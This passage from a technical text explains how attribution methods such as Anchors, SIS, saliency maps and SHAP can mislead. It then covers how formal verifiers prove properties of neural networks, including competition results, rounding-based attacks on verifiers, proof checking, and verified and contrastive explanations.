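with τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05 in the published experiments. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It estimates the precision of each candidate by sampling, spends most of its samples on the candidates that are hardest to separate, and carries the best ten into the next round. Among the rules that pass, it prefers the one that applies to the most inputs. For a picture, the conditions are superpixels that keep their original content, and the samples are pictures in which another image covers everything else.

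*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposed a related method called sufficient input subsets (SIS). SIS replaces features one at a time with their average values in the data, each time picking the feature whose replacement lowers the score least. Once all the features are replaced, it restores them in reverse order until the score is again high enough for the same decision. The restored features are the explanation. SIS is slow, taking about 300,000 runs of the network for a 784-pixel image of a digit. It also shows only that the decision stays the same when every other feature takes its average value, and the decision could change if those features took other values.

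### How often these explanations hold

Wu tested Anchors on 100 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and 100 German traffic signs from the GTSRB collection. For each picture, Wu computed an Anchors explanation, kept the pixels in that explanation fixed and laid other pictures from the same collection over the rest. An explanation counted as intact only if the prediction never changed. The last column below gives the expected number if every explanation held for exactly 95 per cent of backgrounds.

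| Backgrounds tried per explanation | Digits intact (of 100) | Traffic signs intact (of 100) | Expected at exactly 95% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85 | 72 | 60 |
| 100 | 52 | 23 | fewer than 1 |
| 500 | 40 | 16 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 37 | 15 | 0 |

In one case, a new background caused a "keep right" traffic sign to be classified as "yield" with 99.92 per cent confidence. Still, the last column shows that Anchors' rules failed less often than the one time in twenty that its guarantee allows. A rule with that failure rate will almost certainly fail at least once in a thousand attempts. The experiment is therefore little evidence that Anchors is defective, but it is good evidence that the guarantee is too weak for anyone who needs the rule to hold every time.

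*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter criterion with much smaller changes. It counted an explanation as sufficient only if no combination of such changes to the other pixels could alter the prediction. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, each pixel could change by 0.01 in the digits and traffic signs, and by 0.001 in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Across 100 images, Anchors explanations were sufficient for 25 per cent of the digits, 3 per cent of the photographs and 17 per cent of the traffic signs. SIS explanations were sufficient for 22, 0 and 6 per cent respectively. Anchors took about a second or less per image, and SIS took 95 to 554 seconds.

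These figures are low partly because of the networks tested. Bassan and colleagues describe their photograph network as "not very robust", whereas for one digit in Wu's study, no 1 per cent change to any of the pixels could alter the prediction, so even an explanation containing no pixels would have passed. Explanations from Anchors and SIS are also not claimed to withstand the worst combination of changes. But a user who reads "these pixels are enough for the prediction" is unlikely to expect that invisibly small changes to other pixels could overturn it.

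### Why sampling misses rare counterexamples

An explanation can hold across dozens of completely different backgrounds yet fail under changes nobody can see, because random changes tend to cancel out.

Suppose an explanation leaves 400 pixels free, and each can raise or lower the winning class's lead by up to 0.01. The prediction changes if the lead falls by 1. When a tester changes all 400 pixels at random, the increases and decreases mostly cancel, and the lead typically changes by about 0.12. But if every pixel lowers the lead as much as it can, the lead falls by 4. Infinitely many combinations of pixel values therefore change the prediction, but fewer than one random sample in 10¹⁶ would be such a counterexample. At a million samples a second, a tester would need more than 300 years on average to find one. Anchors would estimate this explanation's precision at 100 per cent, which is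 almost exactly right.

Whether such rare counterexamples matter depends on what causes the changes. If the changes are independent random noise, one failure in 10¹⁶ is no cause for concern. But fog brightens all the pixels of a camera image together, and an attacker chooses harmful changes on purpose. In both cases, a combination of changes that is almost impossible under independent random sampling can be quite likely.

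A tester can also search for counterexamples instead of sampling, for example by following the gradient towards a lower lead. In the example above, this finds one immediately. But real networks are nonlinear, so a search can get stuck in a region without counterexamples even when there are some elsewhere. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that the explanation is correct. A proof has to cover all the allowed inputs at once.

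### Saliency maps that barely depend on the network

Some methods fail a much easier test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the saliency map after each layer. A random network has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same cannot be showing what the trained network learned. In a second test, they trained networks on data with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels, then compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

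Maps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer, changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values during the backward pass, produced nearly the same map however many layers were random. Its maps look crisp and convincing, and they closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. With integrated gradients, the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture.

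In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the choice of pictures had biased the result. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a map for a random network and a correct map for a trained one may both highlight the digit. They built tasks in which the correct map was known and should differ from a random network's map. In one task, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit, and another learned to identify the added shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps differed clearly from those of a random network. The plain gradient did equally well.

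The objection weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but a user looking at its map of an ordinary picture still can't tell whether an outline comes from the network or the photograph. Yona and Greenfeld themselves accept that a method that ignores the model is useless for debugging, and conclude that the test may be too easy to pass. Researchers now treat the test as a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls it necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it only as a supplementary check, citing the criticism in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022).

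More recent results are also mixed. In *qZACH-ViT*, integrated gradients changed more than the other methods when the weights were randomised. *Playing the network backward* found that on two networks, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked the pixels very differently after randomisation, but the shapes in their maps stayed similar, with a correlation of about 0.86. This is because both methods colour in superpixels, whose outlines come from the image rather than the network. A viewer who sees a neat patch around a dog's head may wrongly assume that the outline came from the network.

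### What an attribution does not settle

An attribution can be correct by its own definition and still mislead. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have argued that Shapley values can rank a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction above one that is relevant. This can happen even with a simple price list. A car park charges permit holders €1 at any time, and everyone else €4 by day and nothing at night. A permit holder parks at night and pays €1.

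For her, the time of day makes no difference, because the permit alone settles the fee. Suppose that all four combinations of permit and time are equally common. The average fee is then €1.50. It is €1 for permit holders, €0.50 at night, and €1 for permit holders at night. The Shapley values are

permit: ½(1 − 1.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0
night: ½(0.5 − 1.5) + ½(1 − 1) = −0.5

So the irrelevant feature gets all the credit and the permit gets none. A defender of SHAP can reply that the values measure how much, on average, learning each fact changes the expected fee. Learning that it is night lowers the expected fee for someone who doesn't yet know about the permit. This is a fair reply, but it means that a high Shapley value does not show that the prediction depends on the feature. The problem lies in the choice of v rather than in Shapley's formula. If v(S) is instead 1 when the features in S guarantee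 the fee and 0 when they don't, the permit gets 1 and the time of day gets 0.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about every method that is complete (the attributions add up to the change in output) and linear (the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions). SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. For model classes as rich as neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at questions like whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output, or whether the model relies on a spurious feature.

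Two models with a single feature x illustrate the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. The first model outputs x. The second outputs 4·max(0, x) − 6·max(0, x − 0.5), which rises to 2 at x = 0.5 and then falls to 1 at x = 1. Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both cases. But a slight increase in x from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, so a reader can't predict the direction of the change from the attribution alone.

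The theorem shows that these methods can fail, but not how often they do on networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once the question is precise, evaluating the model repeatedly can beat many complex attribution methods. For example, to find out what happens when x increases slightly, one can run the model at x = 1.01.

### What the quick methods are good for

These methods have lasted mainly because they are fast and widely applicable. In Wu's tests, LIME took less than ten seconds per picture and Anchors less than half a minute. LIME could already explain Google's Inception image network in 2016, though each prediction took around ten minutes. The Anchors study covered a translation system. LIME, Kernel SHAP and Anchors need only the model's outputs, so they also work on a model that its owner keeps secret.

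These explanations are also useful for finding faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues studied a classifier that separated Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. Its accuracy was only 57 per cent on web pages about the same subjects. People without training in machine learning then read LIME explanations and marked words for deletion. In under 11 minutes each, they produced classifiers that did much better on the web pages.

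In another experiment, the team deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw the LIME explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look. The test also favored LIME because a highlighted patch could show the fault.

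In all these examples, someone could check what the explanation suggested. DeGrave's team also checked their X-ray networks, by swapping the side markers that the saliency maps had highlighted. A developer who can do this needs a few extra runs of the network to deal with a wrong explanation. A dermatologist seeing a patient, or a customer who has been refused a loan, usually can't run the network again, so the explanation has to be right before it reaches them.

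## How a verifier proves a property of a network

A neural network verifier is a program that checks whether a claim holds for every input in a region, including the infinitely many that are never tested. It either proves the claim, finds an input for which the claim fails, or stops without a result. Engineers mostly use verifiers to check whether small changes to a picture can alter its classification, or whether a network that helps steer an aircraft can give a dangerous command. The same programs can check an explanation such as "these pixels alone determine the prediction", because it is also a claim about every input in a region.

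### Verification queries

A verification query consists of a network f, a region P of inputs, and a set Q of unwanted outputs. In the notation of Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, the question is whether

∃x: x ∈ P and f(x) ∈ Q

or in words, whether any input in the region leads to an unwanted output. Such an input is a counterexample, and it refutes the claim. If no such input exists, the claim is true, and a verifier that can establish this returns "proved". A verifier that can establish neither returns "unknown". (Many tools print SAT for "refuted" and UNSAT for "proved", because they search for an input that satisfies the description of a failure. UNSAT is therefore the good news.)

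The region is usually a box, meaning that every feature has its own range. For a picture, a common choice is to let each pixel differ from its actual value by at most ε, the perturbation size. To hold a feature fixed, one shrinks its range to a single value. The claim about a classifier is generally that class c keeps the highest score, which Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, write as

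min over i ≠ c of ( f_c(x) − f_i(x) ) > 0

The quantity on the left is the margin, the winning class's lead over its closest rival. An earlier example of this kind of query is whether the lender's network picks "grant" for every missed-payments value between 0.2 and 0.6 when the first applicant's account history is fixed at 0.6. Other queries don't involve classes. For example, Collins Aerospace has published queries about networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last, and some of these queries test whether the estimate stays within an expected range whenever the sensor readings do.

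### A network small enough to verify by hand

The following network has three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each between 0 and 1.

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ + x₃)
h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₁)
y = h₁ − h₂ − h₃ + 0.5

ReLU(a) is the usual name for max(0, a), the function that the lender's neurons compute. The output y is the margin of class A, so the network predicts A if y is above 0. For the input (1, 1, 0), the three neurons output 2, 1 and 0. The margin is 1.5, so the network predicts A.

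Suppose x₁ stays at 1 while x₂ and x₃ take any values between 0 and 1. Is the prediction always A? Each neuron is either active and passes on its input, or inactive and outputs 0. Once the state of every neuron is known, the whole network reduces to a weighted sum. Here the inputs to h₁ and h₂ are never negative, so both neurons simply pass them on. The input to h₃ is x₃ − 1, which is never positive, so h₃ is 0. This leaves

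y = (1 + x₂) − (x₂ + x₃) − 0 + 0.5 = 1.5 − x₃

which is at least 0.5 because x₃ is at most 1. A few lines of algebra have proved the claim for infinitely many inputs.

When all three features vary, the first two neurons still pass on their inputs, but h₃ is active for some inputs and inactive for others, so the argument must treat those two cases separately.

- If x₃ ≤ x₁, then h₃ = 0 and y = x₁ − x₃ + 0.5, which is at least 0.5.
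- If x₃ > x₁, then h₃ = x₃ − x₁ and y = 2(x₁ − x₃) + 0.5, which falls to −1.5 when x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 1.

The value of x₂ makes no difference, so (0, 1, 1) is a counterexample to the claim that the network predicts A for every input. Running the network on this input confirms that the claim is false, because the neurons output 1, 2 and 1, which gives y = 1 − 2 − 1 + 0.5 = −1.5.

### Searching the cases

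Each neuron that may be active or inactive in the region can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons allow about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Many are impossible, but a solver has to find out which. As Bassan and colleagues note, verification is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network.

Within a single case, everything is linear, and standard software can quickly determine whether a system of linear equations and inequalities has a solution. The hard part is checking as few cases as possible. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, first treats each neuron's input and output as separate variables and looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints. It then repairs the neurons whose output is wrong for their input, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when repeated repairs fail.

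*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, with a SAT solver, a program for problems with true-or-false variables. The SAT solver keeps track of the neurons' states, active or inactive. When Marabou rules out a combination of states, PICID identifies and records the states that caused the contradiction. If the cause was that neuron 5 was active and neuron 9 inactive, the search can skip every combination with those two states, which is a quarter of all combinations.

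Another approach is to hand the whole problem to a mixed-integer programming solver, the kind of software that airlines use for scheduling. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, write out the usual encoding, which gives every undecided neuron a switch s that is either 0 or 1. In the three-input network, the input to h₃ is a = x₃ − x₁, which lies between −1 and 1, and the encoding becomes

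h₃ ≥ a, h₃ ≥ 0, h₃ ≤ s, h₃ ≤ a + 1 − s

These constraints force h₃ to equal a when s = 1 and to equal 0 when s = 0. The solver then looks for the lowest possible y, and the claim is proved if this minimum is above 0. With all three features free, the minimum is −1.5, and the solver also returns the input that produces it.

The numbers in these constraints come from the lower and upper limits on a, which the program must have beforehand. Tight limits speed up the solver, and a neuron needs no switch if its limits show that it can only be in one state.

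### Interval bounds and linear bounds

The simplest way to get such limits is to compute with ranges instead of numbers, layer by layer. In the three-input network with x₁ fixed at 1, h₁ lies between 1 and 2, h₂ lies between 0 and 2, and h₃ is 0. The lowest margin these ranges allow is

1 − 2 − 0 + 0.5 = −0.5

The true minimum is 0.5, so the claim holds, but the interval calculation can only return "unknown". It computes a separate range for each neuron and does not track that h₁ and h₂ share the input x₂. It therefore combines the lowest value of h₁, which requires x₂ to be 0, with the highest value of h₂, which requires x₂ to be 1, even though no single input can produce both.

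Linear bounds keep this information. CROWN and DeepPoly, two closely related methods from 2018 and 2019, put a straight line above and below each neuron's output instead of a pair of numbers. For a neuron that can only be in one state, the two lines coincide with the output. For an undecided neuron whose input a lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, they are

αa ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ u(a − l) / (u − l)

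where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The program starts at the margin and replaces each neuron by one of its lines, working backwards until the bound on the margin is a weighted sum of the features. The lowest value of that sum is easy to find, because each feature can be set to whichever end of its range lowers the sum.

With x₁ fixed at 1, every neuron in the example has only one possible state, x₂ cancels out, and the linear bound is exactly 1.5 − x₃. This proves the claim that the interval method could not prove. With all three features free, the upper line for h₃ is (a + 1)/2, which gives y ≥ 1.5(x₁ − x₃) and hence y ≥ −1.5. This bound does not prove the claim, but it is lowest at x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 1, and running the network there produces the counterexample.

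Linear bounds can still be too loose. For example, if two neurons receive the same input a, between −1 and 1, the first output minus the second is always 0. But the upper line for the first neuron is (a + 1)/2 and the lower line for the second is αa, so the best upper bound on the difference is 1/2, with α = 1/2. Setting α to 0 or 1, the only two values that DeepPoly uses, gives a bound of 1. A later version of CROWN, α-CROWN, therefore adjusts the slopes of all the undecided neurons together to get the best final bound. The bounds still tend to loosen over many layers, until the lower bound on the margin is negative even though the margin itself never is.

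### Branch and bound

The leading verifiers combine bounds with case splitting. They first compute linear bounds for the whole region. If these don't prove the claim, they search for a counterexample by following the gradient. If they don't find one, they split the problem in two, either by considering one neuron's active and inactive states separately or by halving the range of a feature. Then they repeat these steps on each part, where the bounds are usually tighter because fewer neurons are undecided. For the two identical neurons, splitting makes the bound on the difference exactly 0 in each half, because both output a when a is at least 0 and both output 0 when a is at most 0.

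A split only helps fully if the bounds make use of it. With all three features free in the example network, the case where h₃ is inactive has y = x₁ − x₃ + 0.5. If the program lets x₁ and x₃ range over the whole box, the lowest value of this sum is −0.5, even though inputs with x₃ above x₁ do not belong to this case. The verifier α,β-CROWN corrects for this by adding a multiple β of the condition that defines the case:

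y ≥ x₁ − x₃ + 0.5 + β(x₃ − x₁), with β ≥ 0

This is still a valid lower bound, because x₃ − x₁ is never positive here. With β = 1, the features cancel, leaving y ≥ 0.5. This settles the case, so the search continues only where h₃ is active. All these steps are simple arithmetic on large arrays, so a graphics processor can work on many cases at once. This is the main reason such verifiers handle larger networks than Reluplex did.

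### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it returns "proved" only when the claim holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or disproves the claim. Interval and linear bounds without splitting are sound but incomplete, since they can return "unknown" for a true claim. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks if the solver can split every undecided neuron, because this leaves finitely many cases, each of which is a linear problem. In practice, users set a time limit, so even a complete verifier often returns "unknown".

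Completeness is of little use without soundness. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that a program can be complete merely by searching for counterexamples and returning "true" whenever it finds none. SobolBox samples inputs and then refines the most promising ones, and its developer describes its positive results as "high-confidence but unsound". These results may well be right most of the time, but like the rules from Anchors, they can miss rare counterexamples.

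### How large a network verifiers can handle

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares verifiers by running them on the same queries with hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track (94 per cent) using a single graphics processor. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

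| Networks | Weights and biases | Features | Queries | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, with weights of only +1 or −1 in most layers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
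| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs in 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verification has sped up quickly on the ACAS Xu networks, the oldest of these benchmarks. These networks have 300 neurons each and advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first verified them in 2017, queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 queries within a limit of about two minutes each, and α,β-CROWN took around two seconds for many of them.

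The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty, as the last row shows. α,β-CROWN proved every claim about VGG16, by far the largest network in the table, but left more than a third of the claims about transformers unsettled, although those networks are a thousand times smaller. Difficulty depends mostly on how many neurons are undecided, and that number varies with the region. Some of the VGG16 queries vary a single pixel, which leaves most neurons in one state. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, also multiply together values computed from the input, and these products are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and classify about 60 per cent of their test pictures correctly.

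The choice of queries also affects the percentages. For the two photograph benchmarks and the transformers, the benchmark's organisers removed pictures that could be verified with a simple bound, so the remaining ones are harder than average. Another benchmark gives a fairer idea of what a user could expect. Its designer trained image networks with a method that makes proofs easier, then ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test pictures. One network classified 83.5 per cent of small, unaltered photographs correctly. For 66 per cent of the pictures, the verifier proved that the prediction would stay correct under any change of up to 2 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, and for 6.6 per cent it ran out of time. A similar network, trained and verified for changes of up to 8 levels, classified only 57.2 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, and the verifier proved that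 the prediction would stay correct for 35.5 per cent.

Verifiers can handle image classifiers with millions of weights if the allowed changes are small, and they work best on networks trained with verification in mind. The transformers in the competition's image-classification benchmark are all far smaller than a language model with billions of weights.

### A proof about real numbers

Even a correct proof may not hold for the network people use, because the proof concerns equations over real numbers, whereas computers round each result to a limited number of digits. Rounding makes the order of operations matter. In an example from Szász and colleagues, which uses double precision with downward rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes out as 0 because there is no digit left for the added 1, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes out as 1. Different machines add a neuron's inputs in different orders, and on parallel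 hardware the order can change from one run to the next.

Szász and colleagues attacked verifiers by building networks with a hidden component that detects the precision or the order of operations and changes the network's behaviour on a chosen kind of machine. The equations describe a harmless network, so a verifier can correctly prove them safe, while the deployed program misclassifies its inputs. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Doing the proof in exact arithmetic does not help, because the deployed network still rounds.

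Rounding differences are a serious problem for anyone who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier, but probably a much smaller one for an honestly trained network. Rounding normally changes only the last digits of a score, so it can invalidate a proof only if the margin is very close to 0. A user can guard against that by requiring a margin of at least, say, 0.01. But no fixed margin protects against a network designed to amplify rounding differences.

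Rounding also matters in the competition, because two tools can disagree about an input right at the boundary between two classes and each be right about its own calculation. Since 2026, a counterexample counts as proof that another tool was wrong only if it violates the property with no tolerance when the organisers run the network in one fixed software environment. If it falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but no other tool loses any.

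A more thorough remedy is to verify the program instead of the equations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 examples of neural-network code in C, with known correct verdicts, for testing tools that verify programs. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have known limits, as a possible remedy. They argue that guarantees are considerably harder to compute for deployed networks than for the equations.

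### Bugs in the verifier

Like other large, heavily optimised programs, verifiers have bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded errors for eight of the 13 tools in the main track in 2026, ranging from one each for α,β-CROWN and CORA to 955 for Agate, a newcomer. These counts include false proofs as well as missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug that garbled the counterexamples. An invalid counterexample does little harm, because anyone can run the network on it and see that it doesn't work.

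A false proof is much harder to notice. The organisers normally learn of one only when another tool finds a valid counterexample, so there may be more errors than those recorded. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT returned "proved" for all 200 queries, while the next best tool did so for 123. ACT may have been right, though it made ten errors on other benchmarks. There was little chance of catching a mistake on this one, because its designers had removed every picture for which they could find a counterexample.

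Some benchmarks use problems with known answers to catch false proofs. One turns logic puzzles with known solutions into networks. Another, proposed by the developers of α,β-CROWN, contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual search methods. α,β-CROWN made its only recorded error on this benchmark. Passing these tests does not prove that a verifier's answer to a new query is correct.

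Two researchers built Vibecheck, the second-placed tool, in two months with an AI coding agent, and it settled 3,108 queries without a recorded error. But if an AI system wrote most of a verifier's code, users can rely even less on its authors' care as a reason to trust it.

### Proofs that another program can check

One way to make a verifier trustworthy is to prove that its code is correct. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) does this for the part of the VeRAPAk verifier that divides up the input region. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) considers such a proof close to infeasible for an entire mature verifier. The alternative is to have the verifier produce a proof of each answer that a much simpler program can check, so that users have to trust only the checker.

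The three-input network, with x₁ fixed at 1, gives an idea of what these proofs look like. Suppose there were a counterexample, an input with y ≤ 0. It would have to satisfy four equations:

y − h₁ + h₂ + h₃ = 0.5
h₁ − x₂ = 1
h₂ − x₂ − x₃ = 0
h₃ = 0

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the last two leaves y + x₃ = 1.5. But y is at most 0 and x₃ is at most 1, so their sum cannot exceed 1, and no counterexample exists. The proof consists mainly of the multipliers 1, 1, −1, −1, plus a short justification for h₃ = 0, namely that the neuron's input is never positive. To check the multipliers, a checker only has to multiply, add and compare, however long the verifier took to find them. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a system of linear equations and bounds has no solution.

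If the verifier had to split cases, the proof is a tree that branches wherever the verifier split a neuron, and each branch ends in its own list of multipliers. Isac and colleagues had PICID write its proofs in a standard format and gave them to Carcara, an independent checker that uses exact arithmetic. Over 99 per cent of the proofs passed. PICID gave a wrong answer to one query, and they could use the proof to identify the steps that could have caused the error. Carcara has far less code than PICID, but nobody has formally proved it correct either. Isac and colleagues know of only one formally verified checker for such proofs, and it can handle only small networks because it lacks basic optimisations.

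Proofs also take time and memory. The tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and Elboher and colleagues note that verifiers have to switch off some of their optimisations while they record a proof. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a method for removing unnecessary steps from proofs. Its best version shrank them by 37 to 82 per cent on average and cut checking time by 30 to 88 per cent. Elboher and colleagues propose proving the claim for a smaller network whose range of outputs encloses that of the original, and separately proving that it does, but they have not yet tested how much this saves.

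PICID's proofs don't cover its first step, in which it translates the network and the claim into equations and simplifies them. A mistake in that step could produce a valid proof about the wrong network. The checker's exact arithmetic also doesn't answer the objection of Szász and colleagues, because the equations it checks describe the ideal network. So far only a handful of verifiers produce proofs, and the competition doesn't require them. Ladner and colleagues describe such a requirement as a longer-term goal.

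## What a verified explanation says

Suppose a network diagnoses flu in a patient who sneezes, has a headache, weighs 70 kg and is 40 years old. Gomes and colleagues use this case to illustrate an explanation with two features, sneezing and headache. The claim is that the network will diagnose flu in anyone who sneezes and has a headache, whatever their weight and age. If a sound verifier proves the claim, the two features are a verified explanation.

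### The definition

Let x be the input and S a set of features. S is an explanation for perturbation size ε if the following holds for every input x′:

if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i in S, and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every other feature i, then class(x′) = class(x)

If the features in S keep their actual values and every other feature changes by at most ε in either direction, the prediction cannot change. This holds for every combination of such changes, including those where the other features all change at once and by different amounts. A verifier can check a given S with a single query.

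Some networks output a number instead of a class, such as the one that estimates how far an aircraft has strayed from the middle of the taxiway. For these, Wu replaces the last condition with

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ

where δ is the largest change in the output that the user will accept. For one picture, the taxiway network estimated 3.91 metres when the true distance was 3.94. With a δ of half a metre, a verified explanation would guarantee that the estimate stays between 3.41 and 4.41 metres.

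That guarantee applies to the network's output even when the output is wrong, and a verified explanation of a wrong prediction can help to find the fault. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) examined a network that rated the film review "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative. They concluded from the explanation that the network had reacted to the word "not" without recognising the double negation.

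### From arbitrary changes to limited ones

The first versions of the definition had no ε. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) looked for a minimal part of the input that guarantees the classifier's decision whatever values the other features take. In one of its examples, a poor entrance exam and a poor grade average are enough for a rejection. It called this a "prime-implicant explanation", a name borrowed from logic. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) extended the idea to any model that can be written as a set of constraints, including neural networks. Its term, "abductive explanation", comes from abduction, which is reasoning from an outcome back to what would account for it. The method could handle only tiny networks, which Wu describes as having a single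 layer of 15 or 20 neurons and distinguishing only two digits.

La Malfa and colleagues explained networks that judge the tone of a text. The features are words, and the network receives each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. If the words outside the explanation can change into anything, almost no prediction is guaranteed to stay the same, and the only explanation is usually the entire text. They therefore limited the changes. Even a small limit can be too loose. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest explanation already contained every word when embeddings could move by only ε = 0.1. In most of their experiments, they instead let the embedding of each word outside the explanation vary within the smallest box containing the embeddings of its k nearest words.

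### Several explanations for one prediction

The three-input network from the previous section predicts class A for the input (1, 1, 0). Its formula simplifies to a rule that predicts A whenever x₃ − x₁ < 0.25. The free features can take any value between 0 and 1. By the earlier proof, {x₁} is a verified explanation. {x₃} is another, because x₃ cannot exceed x₁ if it stays at 0. Fixing x₂ alone is not enough, since (0, 1, 1) is a counterexample.

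The set {x₁, x₂} also satisfies the definition, and so does the whole input, but both include features the guarantee doesn't need. A minimal explanation is one from which no feature can be dropped without losing the guarantee, and a smallest explanation is one with the fewest features. Here {x₁} and {x₃} are both minimal and both smallest, but a minimal explanation isn't always a smallest one. *Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) describes a network with three yes-or-no features in which the first two form a minimal explanation, although the third is enough by itself. Removing features from the two-feature explanation can't produce the smaller one, because the smaller one uses a different feature.

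A single prediction can have many minimal explanations. Suppose a network predicts A when at least five of its ten yes-or-no features are "yes", and all ten are "yes" for a particular input. Any five of those features then form a minimal explanation, and there are 252 ways to choose five.

A prediction can have more than one minimal explanation, which makes a verified explanation easy to misread. "x₁ alone determines the prediction" is true of the three-input network, but a reader may take it to mean that x₃ doesn't matter, when x₃ alone also determines the prediction. Whoever presents the explanation can also choose which one to show. If a lender has two minimal explanations for a refusal and one is embarrassing, it can show the customer the other without saying anything false.

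### Contrastive explanations

People who dislike a decision usually want to know what could have changed it. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set C of features that can change the prediction when they alone vary. In symbols, there is some x′ with

x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i outside C, |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i in C, and class(x′) ≠ class(x)

In the three-input network, changing only x₁ or only x₃ never alters the prediction, but changing both can. The only contrastive explanation, or set of features to change, is therefore {x₁, x₃}. A counterfactual, such as the input (0, 1, 1), is a specific altered input with a different prediction, so it also gives the new values.

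If the second applicant's features can take any value from 0 to 1, either a missed-payments value below 0.2 or an account history above 0.68 would have been enough for the lender's network to give her the loan. Each feature is therefore a contrastive explanation by itself, so she learns of two separate ways to get the loan. But her only verified explanation is both features together, which is her whole application.

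The two kinds of explanation determine each other. The minimal explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, and the same is true with the two kinds swapped.

A set of features S is an explanation exactly when it hits every contrastive explanation, meaning that it contains at least one feature from each. If S fails to hit some contrastive explanation C, all the features in C are free and can change the prediction, so S is not an explanation. Conversely, if S is not an explanation, some allowed change to the features outside S alters the prediction. Those features must include a contrastive explanation, which S fails to hit. The minimal explanations are therefore the minimal sets that hit every contrastive explanation. Similarly, a set of features can change the prediction exactly when the features outside it are not an explanation,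 which means that every minimal explanation has at least one feature in the set.

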